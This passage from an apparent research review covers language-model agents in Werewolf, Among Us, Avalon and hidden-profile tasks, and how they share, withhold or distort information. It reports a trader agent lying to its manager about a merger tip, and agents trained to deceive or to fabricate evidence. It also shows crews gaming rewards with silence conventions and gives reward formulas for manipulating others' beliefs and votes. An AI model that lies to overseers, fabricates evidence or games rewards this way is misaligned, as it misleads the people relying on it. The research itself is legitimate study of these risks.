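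These models are from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. A comparison with simpler programs will stay relevant longer. The researchers built players from word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Such a player has no model of its partner. It picks a hint close to the keyword when giving hints, and the keyword closest to the hint when guessing. A pair of these players with the same embeddings outperformed every team of language models in the main comparison. But when the two players had different embeddings and gave less obvious hints, most of their games ended in misunderstandings, and embedding players won no games when they had to interpret hints from people. The best language model in that role, Claude 3.7, won 17%, compared with 40% for the original human partners.

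Good teamwork between copies of one model, including in the Clocktower games, is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

### What counts as theory of mind?

Riemer and colleagues define an agent's theory of mind by how well it adapts to others, even if it has no explicit model of their minds. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where an agent can in principle behave just as well without a model of its environment. On this view, we learn little about how an agent will treat its partners by asking whether it really represents beliefs. Lin and Hou likewise argue that opponent models matter in practice whatever the mechanism behind them. Keller and Eisenmann object to dismissing AI models' abilities as memorisation, and suggest that a model's theory of mind may look different from a person's.

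Sceptics can reply that this definition is too broad, since by regret alone, a program that counts moves has a better theory of mind than Llama-2. *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), reports a talk by the psychologist Geoff Bird, who called for abandoning inadequate tests and considers generalisation across contexts central to theory of mind. The editors see no agreement on what theory of mind in AI is, or on whether it needs to resemble the biological version.

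A functional test can answer much of this objection if it gives the agent no repeated moves to count. The counting program succeeds because it sees the same opponent make the same move repeatedly. It would be useless in Ackerman's game, where every scenario starts afresh and the right action depends on what a teammate has seen. Models that reason before acting do well in that game, which is the best behavioural evidence so far that some agents use other players' beliefs to choose their actions and don't just describe those beliefs.

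Looking inside a model could provide stronger evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who trained linear probes on two models, each with about seven billion parameters, while the models read false-belief stories. The probes could distinguish what a character believed from what was true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that nested beliefs, about what one character thinks another believes, reuse the internal slot that holds simple ones. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. A more convincing experiment would change only the model's internal record of what a teammate believes, then check whether the model still tells that teammate about the ball.

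## When do agents share information, and when do they withhold it?

An agent that knows a teammate holds a false belief must still decide whether to correct it. In Ackerman's game, telling the teammate about the ball carried a half-point penalty. In Werewolf, a seer who shares the result of an inspection may be killed for it, and in an office, an agent may break a confidence by sharing what it knows. The agent therefore has to weigh what the listener gains from a fact against the harm that sharing it could do. But even when sharing carries no penalty, language models often leave out the fact their group needs.

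### The seer's decision

*Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) treats the timing of the seer's announcement as the village's core problem. In one of its sample games, the seer finds a werewolf but dies before telling anyone, and the werewolves win.

Suppose the seer has found one of two werewolves, and the village's chance of winning is

- 50% if he says so today, because the village executes that werewolf but the other one kills him tonight;
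- 70% if he stays silent, survives and reports two inspections tomorrow;
- 20% if he stays silent and dies before telling anyone.

If *s* is his chance of surviving until tomorrow's discussion, silence gives the village a chance of 0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.5*s*. This is better than 50% if *s* is above 60%. If the werewolves choose at random among six possible victims, and the village doesn't execute him first, *s* is 5/6 and silence gives 62%. If the werewolves already suspect him and *s* is only 1/2, silence gives 45%, so he should speak. Waiting has little point in very small games. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (2024) recommends that the seer in a five-player game reveal himself on the first day, because that day usually decides the result.

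These numbers apply when everyone believes the seer. Now suppose a werewolf responds by claiming to be the seer too. The villagers believe the real seer 60% of the time. Otherwise they execute him, which leaves them a 10% chance of winning. If he speaks today, their chance of winning is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. If he waits, the werewolf could make the same claim tomorrow, so their chance falls from 62% to 42%, which is still better than if he speaks today.

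The decision changes if the werewolf claims to be the seer first. If the real seer stays silent, the villagers hear only the false claim and will probably execute an innocent player. If that leaves them a 15% chance of winning, the seer should contradict the werewolf at once, since speaking up gives them a 34% chance.

A false claim is also risky for the werewolves, because the village can infer from two rival claims that one of the claimants is probably on the werewolves' side. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (2024) includes this point in its agents' prompt. The false claimant also has to invent a consistent story. In a transcript from *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026), a language model on the werewolf's side claimed to have inspected the real seer and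 found that he was a werewolf. When another player asked why it had chosen him, it cited his quick counterclaim, although the inspection would have taken place the night before, when nobody had claimed anything. One speaker still said the claim might have been a misunderstanding.

The seer's findings about innocent players can be even more valuable than his findings about werewolves. *Mafia*, by Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, shows this for very large games. A mafia somewhat larger than the square root of the number of players is almost certain to win if there is no detective, but with one detective it loses unless it makes up a fixed fraction of the players. The detective helps mainly by telling innocent players who else is innocent, so that they can vote together after his death. Wang objects that this strategy doesn't fit the usual rules of Werewolf, partly because it relies on private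 conversations during the day. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) adds that earlier work of this kind gave only bounds and didn't prove its strategies optimal.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can fail to share information even when all their members want the same result. Social psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which dates back to Stasser and Titus (1985) and asks a group to choose between several options. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members alone know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), for example, groups of three people had to decide whom to hire. People tend to talk about what everyone already knows. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups were much less likely to find the right answer when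 the facts were split between members.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the task for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents must choose between going to West City, East Town and North Hill during a disaster. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that the other two places are well prepared. Each agent also knows one more fact:

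- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The dam will flood the bridge and the fire has probably closed the tunnel, so the group should go to North Hill, which still has a driveway. But an agent that knows only about the truck can't easily tell that what it knows matters. It also isn't told that the others have different information, so it may assume that everyone has read the same briefing.

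On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. On the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussing split information, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, with 67.1%.

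Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them. The table shows how often the agents chose correctly with each change.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and questions the favourite option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
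| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models combined the facts almost perfectly once agents had shared them, so the main problem was getting agents to share. Asking agents to disclose facts helped less than forcing them to. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 47% when the prompt told agents to share everything they knew.

These models date from 2025, but some newer ones have related problems. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if it had privately given one answer but then publicly stated the majority's. Their mathematical model shows when discussion can rescue a team in which nearly everyone starts out wrong. It uses three rates:

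- *c*, the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority hides it;
- *a*, the probability that an agent who hides its view then adopts the majority's answer privately;
- *γ*, the net rate at which openly stated disagreement moves agents towards the correct answer.

In each round, the share of agents with the correct answer is multiplied by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority loses members who conform and gains members persuaded by open disagreement. It grows only if *c* is below *c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, for example, *c*\* is about 0.55, so the team can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

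Teams generally gained less from discussion the further they were above their own threshold, as the model predicts, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often but were quicker to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, disclosed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

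Sharing a fact doesn't ensure that the group will use it. According to *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), an agent's memory may drop the fact before the final decision. The paper also cites an experiment in which an AI facilitator got people to share more information but didn't improve their decisions.

### Telling the right colleague

Agents in a hidden-profile task can safely share everything with everyone, but office work often requires them to withhold some information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents have to share some facts and protect others. In one, a manager, a human-resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the human-resources agent must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

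Each agent can see which of its facts it may share and which it must keep secret. A label on every fact shows whether it can go in a public message or only in a private one. The agent also has a goal that hints at what it needs to learn, and a guide to which colleague knows about which subject. Only the evaluator can see exactly which facts the agent should learn and which it must not.

GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts fact by fact, and fixed formulas turned its judgements into four scores between 0 and 1:

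- **Disclosure.** Let *E* be the set of recipients and channels to which a fact should go, and *A* the set to which the agent sent it. The score is |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*E* ∪ *A*|. For a secret, *E* is empty, so the agent scores 1 for keeping it and 0 for revealing it.
- **Inquiry.** The same formula measures whether an agent asked the right colleague for each fact it needed, through the right channel.
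- **Privacy violations.** This is the number of times agents revealed secrets in public or exposed facts to someone who must not learn them, divided by the number of private facts and capped at 1.
- **Efficiency.** This is higher the earlier an agent receives the facts it needs, based on the median round.

The overall score is

(disclosure × inquiry × (1 − violations) × efficiency)^(1/4)

An agent can't do well by saying nothing, because it would keep its secrets but score zero for inquiry and therefore zero overall.

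YS and colleagues tested six models with a basic prompt, a privacy checklist and two theory-of-mind prompts. Before each turn, a model with the "coach" prompt analysed what the others knew, wanted and thought about the agent. A model with the "belief record" prompt kept a running account of these things. The table shows overall scores, with privacy violations in brackets.

| | Basic prompt | Coach | Belief record |
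|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 (9.2%) | 0.32 (1.9%) | 0.40 (2.7%) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.40 (10.6%) | 0.48 (7.6%) | 0.51 (4.1%) |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 (8.1%) | 0.62 (5.5%) | 0.61 (7.6%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 (24.3%) | 0.48 (6.7%) | 0.56 (8.6%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.20 (3.5%) | 0.30 (3.1%) | 0.33 (2.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 (1.5%) | 0.29 (0.7%) | 0.30 (1.5%) |

Both theory-of-mind prompts improved every model's overall score. To check whether the structured notes alone explained this, YS and colleagues had GPT-4o keep a similar record of its own plans. It scored 0.33 with that record and 0.40 with a record of the other agents, and its violation rate was 7.1% rather than 2.7%. Thinking about the other agents therefore seems to have helped, although GPT-5's violation rate was lowest (3.8%) with the privacy checklist.

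YS and colleagues identify asking questions as the agents' main weakness. No model scored above 0.32 for inquiry, and in about 80% of the failures the agent never asked at all. But agents get no inquiry credit for facts a colleague volunteers, even though they have no need to ask for them. GPT-5 with the coach scored 0.99 for efficiency and only 0.29 for inquiry, so it typically got the facts it needed almost at once, often without asking properly. The geometric mean of its other three average scores is about 0.90, so its overall score of 0.62 makes it look worse at managing information than it was.

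The study also finds that better disclosure doesn't have to reduce privacy, because prompts that improved one often improved the other. Part of this overlap is automatic, since keeping a secret raises the disclosure score. But GPT-4o's efficiency also rose from 0.16 to 0.35 with the coach, so its agents received more of what they needed, or received it sooner.

### Withholding or distorting facts on purpose

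Agents in these office scenarios had instructions to keep secrets, but other agents may withhold information for their own benefit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls withholding or misreporting strategic if it raises the agent's expected payoff and leaves the system no better off than truthful reporting would.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a Llama-3.1-8B agent playing a trader. The agent received a tip about a merger, made a trade and decided in its private reasoning to leave the tip out of its report. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it said it had relied "solely" on public data and market sentiment. The paper calls this concealment by omission, but the agent's answer to its manager was a lie.

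*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one dishonest agent can reduce a group's accuracy. Five agents each saw part of an object's movements and had to work out where it ended up. In one story, a turnip's last move is from a green bottle to a green pantry, and both Hannah and Lucas see it. In the dishonest version, Hannah claims that the turnip then went back to the bottle. The researchers ran 120 stories, each in an honest and a dishonest version, with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. A majority of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the dishonest ones.

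In another test with GPT-5.5, the dishonest agent left before the discussion began. If it left without sharing any information, the others were right in 93 of 120 stories, or 77.5%. If it left after lying, they were right in only about 31%. Silence did little harm because the other four had enough evidence between them. In a hidden-profile task, where a necessary fact may be known to only one agent, that agent's silence alone could make the group fail.

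The agents who believed Hannah may have been reasoning sensibly. Lucas reported that the turnip went into the pantry, and Hannah's story agrees but adds a later move. Without a reason to suspect a lie, it makes sense to believe the more recent report. The experiment shows how vulnerable a trusting group is, but is weaker evidence that the models can't weigh conflicting testimony.

### Telling oversights, leaks and deception apart

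Suppose the human-resources agent in the layoff scenario also knows the legal notice period. The manager proposes a date that is too early, and the agent says nothing. It may not have realised that the manager needed this fact, or it may have withheld it to make the plan fail. The transcript and the SOTOPIA-TOM disclosure score would be the same in both cases. If the agent instead mentions the employee's protected leave, a reader who doesn't know that this information was secret may think the agent is being open and helpful.

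Leaks are the easiest of these failures to identify, because researchers only need to compare each message with a list of who may learn what, and through which channel. The violation score is based on this comparison, but it doesn't show whether the agent forgot the rule, misunderstood it or broke it deliberately.

An oversight should become less common when someone points out that the fact matters. Researchers can ask the agent privately what the manager needs to know, or tell it that its colleagues have different information. If the agent then shares the notice period, it probably hadn't realized this was worth mentioning. Forced disclosure, as in HiddenBench, instead tests whether the group would use the fact if it heard it.

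Researchers can test whether an agent is withholding information to mislead by running the same conversation twice, rewarding the agent once if the plan succeeds and once if it fails. If the agent keeps quiet about the notice period only when it gains from failure, the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. The agent's private reasoning can add evidence that it planned to mislead. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, records this reasoning in scratchpads that other players can't see.

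One-sided sharing doesn't prove deception. Mansuri and colleagues' reasoning models favoured evidence for their own answers even though nobody had given them a reason to mislead their teammates. The total amount of disclosure isn't a reliable measure either. Agents that share more after training may be overlooking fewer useful facts, leaking more secrets, or both.

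## How are agents trained to play against deceivers?

To train an agent for these games, researchers need to decide what counts as good play. It is hard to judge any one sentence by who won, because the result comes at the end of a long conversation among several players. Some researchers therefore reward agents for changing what others believe, identifying hidden roles or influencing votes. Others still reward agents for winning but limit what they have to learn from the result.

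### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded an agent directly for giving others a false idea of its role, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. Their game, Rescue the General, has no conversation, so soldiers can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier cuts wood. Only red can see which team nearby soldiers belong to.

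During training, red estimates how each action would change another soldier's opinion of it. For an action *a*, it calculates

ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ_z π_z(*a*) *P*(*z*)

Here π_z(*a*) is the probability that a soldier from team *z* would take this action, and *P*(*z*) is red's estimate of the probability the observer assigns to red being on team *z*. By Bayes' rule, the action multiplies the observer's suspicion by ρ. Red receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive if the action makes it look less like a red soldier.

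A blue soldier who knows nothing about a stranger should give him a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Suppose red and blue soldiers each walk towards a tree 10% of the time, and green soldiers 70% of the time. If a red soldier walks towards a tree, ρ is 0.10/0.22 ≈ 0.45. The blue soldier's estimate of the chance that he is red falls from 20% to 9%, and the red soldier earns a bonus of about 0.79 (using natural logarithms). Now suppose red soldiers fire at someone 40% of the time, green soldiers 5% and blue soldiers 10%. If the red soldier fires instead of walking towards a tree, ρ is about 2.7, the estimate rises from 20% to 53%, and he loses about 0.98.

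Red must base these estimates on what it thinks the observer has seen. If it shoots at the general, it gives itself away only to an observer who knows the general is there. This requires second-order theory of mind, because red has to consider what the observer believes about red's situation.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without. By the end, blue soldiers gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.707 when it hadn't. The researchers calculate that a blue soldier who relied only on the number of players in each team would score 0.659. They conclude that deception left the blue team worse informed than if it had observed nothing, but the score of 0.617 has a margin of error of 0.08, so the true value could be above 0.659. The difference of 0.09 between the two groups is also smaller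 than its margin of error, which is about 0.11.

The bonus had little effect on the game's result. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is +10, so red still lost most games. Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive. Either deception helped red little in this game or red couldn't discover a useful form of it by trial and error. But the green soldier learned to hide its role without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to stop looking like green so that blue wouldn't shoot it.

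The method also needs information that a deceiver would rarely have outside a simulation. Red learned to predict the other players' beliefs by comparing its guesses with their actual estimates, which were available because the researchers ran every player. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) considers the potential harm limited because the method needs discrete actions and observable beliefs, which restricts it to small groups in closed environments.

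### Rewarding crewmates for finding the impostor

Agents can also be rewarded for moving others towards the truth. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a text game based on Among Us, with four crewmates and one impostor. In each meeting, every living player speaks twice before the vote. Before the discussion and after each message, the software prompts the crewmates to say whom they would vote for and records the probability they give each player.

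The researchers split communication into listening and speaking. To train listening, they show the model the correct answer. If *pₖ* is the probability that crewmate *k* gives to the true impostor, the loss that training tries to reduce is

*L* = −log *pₖ*

The loss falls from 1.39 when *pₖ* is 25% to 0.22 when it is 80%. Training on this loss teaches crewmates to interpret what they have seen and what others say about it.

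There is no correct answer for what a crewmate should say, so speaking requires reinforcement learning. Let *B* be the sum of *pₖ* over all living crewmates. The speaker's reward is

*r* = *B* after the message − *B* before it

Suppose three living crewmates assign the true impostor probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and a message changes these to 40%, 40% and 60%. Their sum, *B*, rises from 1.0 to 1.4, so the speaker earns 0.4. Impostors receive the same amount with the sign reversed, which rewards them for leading the crew away from the truth.

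The software asks after every message, so a speaker doesn't get credit for someone else's argument, which could happen with Mirakhor's measurements before and after a whole meeting. But the first crewmate to mention a fact gets all the credit for it, even if the next speaker would have mentioned it.

Sarkar and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model. Before training, it won less than 20% of its games as the crew. Reinforcement learning with rewards for winning and completing tasks raised its win rate considerably, but the model still couldn't identify the impostor. A model that had already learned to listen lost that ability during this training and voted for everyone with equal probability. Adding both the listening loss and the speaking reward to this training doubled the win rate.

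Most of that gain came from listening. The speaking reward added relatively little, probably because the model already shared its suspicions once it had learned to form them. The impostor in this comparison was also weak, since it had learned only to predict who the impostor was, not to play well. In later rounds, the researchers trained impostors to beat the crew. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so its skills were useful against more than the first opponent.

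The trained crewmates accused other players directly and supported their accusations with observations, such as that Green was leaving the room where the body was. They also made up evidence when it helped convince others to vote for the impostor. The reward encourages this because it measures whether listeners reach the correct conclusion, but not whether the speaker's statements are true. Impostors learned to copy the crew's way of speaking and accuse someone else in return. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder sometimes believed them.

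Some early crews found ways to win without learning to discuss anything. In some runs, all the crewmates learned to stay silent, so they could vote out the only player who spoke. In others, they stayed in the starting room, where they would see a murder or could vote out anyone who left. Such tricks gave the crew almost perfect win rates at first but would fail against an impostor who knew about them. The researchers kept one crewmate's behaviour fixed so that the others couldn't rely on everyone adopting the same convention.

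### Choosing among possible statements in Werewolf

A player in Werewolf can say almost anything, which makes learning by trial and error very slow. The Diplomacy agent Cicero avoided part of this problem by planning moves on the board and then writing messages to fit them. Werewolf has no board, so researchers training agents for it needed another way to reduce the number of choices.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* lets a language model propose several actions and trains a much smaller network to choose between them. The language model, which doesn't change during training, first estimates every player's role and reliability, then writes options with different strategies. The small network learns which option to pick by playing against current and earlier versions of itself, and against language models with fixed styles of play.

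This separation corrects a bias that reasoning alone doesn't remove. In 100 games of rock, paper, scissors, GPT-4 always worked out that it should choose at random, but then chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a plain language-model agent chose one player as its first victim more often than the others, so a doctor could have learned whom to protect. The trained agent chose its first victim almost uniformly. As the doctor, it also learned to protect itself on the first night, doing so 94% of the time, compared with 62% for the plain agent.

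Removing the small network and letting the language model choose among its own options reduced the agent's win rate from 30% to 23% as the village and from 70% to 61% as the werewolves. To reach the higher rates, the agent had to learn which option to choose as well as generate several.

The researchers recruited 160 people to test the agent. When it played with six people, its side won 36% of games as the village and 67% as the werewolves. When a person took its place, the rates were 38% and 66%. The researchers call this human-level performance, but each rate comes from about 100 games and one player in seven has only a limited effect on the result, so a moderately better or worse player could have produced similar numbers.

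The agent can still only choose from what its language model happens to suggest. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, therefore trained the language model as well. They repeated three steps:

1. The model plays against itself and writes several different statements at each turn. A program groups statements with similar meanings, so that "claim to be the seer and accuse someone" becomes a single move.
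2. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation learns how to play this simplified game.
3. The model trains on pairs of statements written for the same situation, so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one. This technique is known as direct preference optimisation. The new model then generates new statements for the first step.

The regret of a move is how much better the agent would have done, in total, by always making that move instead of following its current strategy. After round *t*, the algorithm updates it by

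*Rₜ*(*a*) = *Rₜ₋₁*(*a*) + *u*(*a*) − *u*(σₜ)

where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff from move *a* and *u*(σₜ) is the payoff from the current strategy. If the strategy wins half the time and a false claim to be the seer would win 58%, the regret for that claim grows by 0.08. The algorithm then makes the move more often. The paper says that the third step prefers statements with lower regret, but by its own formula higher regret marks a better move, so this is probably a slip in the description.

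Xu and colleagues found that werewolves sometimes gave away their own role in the first round of training. By the later rounds, the werewolves had stopped doing this, and they invented inspection results and defended each other by casting suspicion on other players. Seers learned to ask everyone to vote for the same suspect. Against the final version of the agent, the werewolves' win rate rose from 54% after one round to 73% after three, and the village's rose from 18% to 27%.

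It is unclear whether training the language model produced a stronger agent than training only the small network. The new agent won 73% of its games as the werewolves and 27% as the village, while the older one won 69% and 25% against the same opponent. The new agent's win rates each have a reported uncertainty of about 11 points, which is larger than the differences between the two agents. Both studies also used models that are now old, so their methods are more interesting than their win rates.

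Comparing two statements requires two responses to the same situation, but the same situation rarely occurs twice in a long conversation. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which doesn't need pairs. Each response is labelled either desirable or unacceptable, and training makes the model more likely to produce desirable responses and less likely to produce unacceptable ones. The researchers collected these responses from games between a variety of models.

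Ye and colleagues report that their agent won 61% of its nine-player Werewolf games on average across different models. This was a relative improvement of 23.0% over GPT-4o, which implies a win rate of about 50% for GPT-4o, and of 10.9% over agents that separate decisions from language, which implies about 55% for those agents. The agent also won 60% of its games against expert human players. In blind tests, its detection rate was 48.9%, which is close to chance if judges had to decide between human and machine. A weakness of any such method is that it depends on the labels. If a werewolf's persuasive lie is labeled desirable, training makes similar lies more likely.

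### Comparing several attempts at the same game

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, needs neither labels for single statements nor a simplified list of moves. As in He and colleagues' training study, the model plays several games from the same starting position, and the algorithm compares their rewards. If game *g* has reward *R_g*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the weight of that game is

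*A_g* = (*R_g* − μ) / σ

Suppose the model wins two of eight playthroughs of one deal. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each win gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each loss gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The algorithm then makes the words the model produced in the two games it won more likely and those in the six it lost less likely. It limits how much one update can change these probabilities. A penalty also keeps the model close to its original version, so that it continues to write normal language.

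The weights depend on how difficult the deal is. If the model wins seven of the eight games, each win gets +0.38 and the loss gets −2.65, so an unexpected result has more influence than an expected one. If it wins or loses all eight, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This can waste a lot of computation when one side is much stronger than the other.

### Why one sentence rarely deserves the credit for a win

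GRPO compares whole games, so by default it gives everything the model said in a game the same score. Suppose the model plays the village. In one of its two wins, the seer correctly accuses a werewolf, but another villager accuses the witch for no good reason. The village wins only because the second werewolf mistakenly votes for his partner. Both accusations get +1.73. In one of the lost games, a villager makes an excellent argument that nobody accepts, and it gets −0.58.

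Credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a result, is especially hard in hidden-role games because a sentence affects the result only through how other players interpret it. The same sentence may work on one group of listeners but not another, and later speakers may repeat it, contradict it or make it irrelevant.

Over enough games, these accidents partly cancel out, since useful statements occur more often in games that end in a win. But the number of games needed can be very large. If a certain kind of statement raises the village's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a researcher would need about 1,600 games with the statement and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Reinforcement learning can change the model without first establishing significance, but it has to learn from the same noisy results,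 and for many kinds of statement at once.

### Training on the result in six games

In a 2026 preprint, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues tested how serious this problem is. They trained one player in each of six games and kept the other players' models fixed. The trained player changed roles between games where the rules allowed. Its reward was 1 if its side achieved its goal and 0 otherwise, so the averages in the table are approximately win rates.

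| Game | Average during training | At the end | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | Highest overall |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | Started at 0.23 |
| Werewolf | – | 0.38 | Reached 0.88, then fell |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | Close to the start | No lasting gain |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | Mostly flat |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 0.48 | 0.50 | Reached 0.75, then fell |

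In Secret Hitler, players elect governments whose policies give clues about their members' loyalties. One Night Werewolf has only one night and one vote. In Spyfall, players question each other to find a spy, and in Deception, they use clues to find a murderer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on results alone doesn't reliably teach a model to play these games. They see Secret Hitler as the clearest success, but the model's final score there was hardly higher than its average, so it may have been good at the game from early on. Its score rose more in Avalon, though from a very low start.

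Other researchers have had more success with this reward. He et al. found it sufficient in their training study, and SPIRAL, a self-play method for simpler games, also relies on it. The results here may have been poor because only one player was learning. The other players, whom training couldn't improve, had a large influence on who won.

When the researchers trained the model in one fixed Avalon role at a time, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It also began to write much less, often just agreeing with others during the missions and saving its effort for the final guess at who Merlin was. This fits the credit-assignment explanation well, because the Assassin's result depends heavily on one decision, while the result for Merlin or an ordinary good player depends on dozens of statements and votes.

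### Rewarding correct guesses about roles

Zhang and colleagues next rewarded models for identifying hidden roles, regardless of how the game ended. The models read part of a game and had to say who was good or evil in Avalon, or who the werewolves were in Werewolf. The table shows the models' approximate scores early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
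| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Placeholder | 0.29 → 0.38 |

The preprint describes its Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B as a placeholder until a stable run is complete, so the curve can't yet count as evidence. Earlier runs had shown a conflict between finding evil players and recognising good ones, so the researchers changed the reward.

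The other models all improved, although the Avalon scores are less impressive than they look. Calling everyone good in a five-player game with two evil players gives an accuracy of 0.60, and several models started at about that level. Qwen2.5-7B made the largest gain. Its Werewolf score rose by 15 to 36 percentage points in four separate runs, so the improvement wasn't due to one lucky run.

Training also seems to have taught Qwen2.5-7B to use new evidence that had previously made it less accurate. Before training, its accuracy in Avalon fell from about 0.58 on the first mission to 0.41 on the third, even though more votes and mission results were available by then. After training, it scored about 0.71 on the first mission and 0.80 on the third. The Werewolf scores followed the same pattern, with the largest gain on the third day.

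### Rewarding influence over votes

A player who knows the werewolves' identities must still persuade the other players. To train persuasion separately, Zhang and colleagues used the Minion role in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. As the Minion, the model chose an innocent player as its target and earned a reward if the others voted for that player rather than the werewolf.

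Votes for the chosen target rose with all five models, by 28.7% with DeepSeek-7B, 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% with GLM-4-9B, 3.2% with Qwen2.5-14B and 2.1% with Qwen3-4B. In four further runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the gain ranged from 7.0% to 26.3%. Qwen2.5-7B's messages also became much longer. Length alone can't explain the results, though, since DeepSeek-7B improved most and its messages grew only moderately.

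A second task produced more consistent gains. In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model and voted again. The reward depended mainly on whether the final vote produced the model's target decision, and partly on how many votes had moved toward it. The rate of target decisions rose by between 10.6% and 21.3% across the five models.

This second reward is more precise because it compares the same players' votes with and without the message. In One Night Werewolf, other players speak before the final vote, so the Minion may get credit or blame for what they say. Neither reward distinguishes a sound argument from a misleading one. A model could learn to repeat itself or sound confident if that were enough to change the other models' votes.

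Trying to influence others can even harm a player's own side. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues gave the village different instructions in Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with ordinary instructions, but only 12% when it had to plan how to influence others. It won 30% when it had to write down its beliefs about roles instead, and 34% when it had to do both. Without first working out whom to suspect, it may have been persuading the village to execute the wrong people. The other four models did better with the influence instructions alone, some slightly and others considerably, so the harm wasn't general.

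### Training a whole side together

Finally, the researchers combined these rewards and trained every player on one side. Each player kept its own private information, but they all used the same model. The reward was

*R* = λ₁*R*_read + λ₂*R*_influence + λ₃*R*_events − λ₄*P*_format − λ₅*P*_leak

*R*_read measures how well players identify hidden roles, and *R*_influence measures whether others act as they intended. *R*_events rewards useful steps such as executing a werewolf or protecting a teammate. The last two terms penalise invalid responses and illegal disclosure of secret information. The λ values set the weight of each term, and no term rewards winning itself.

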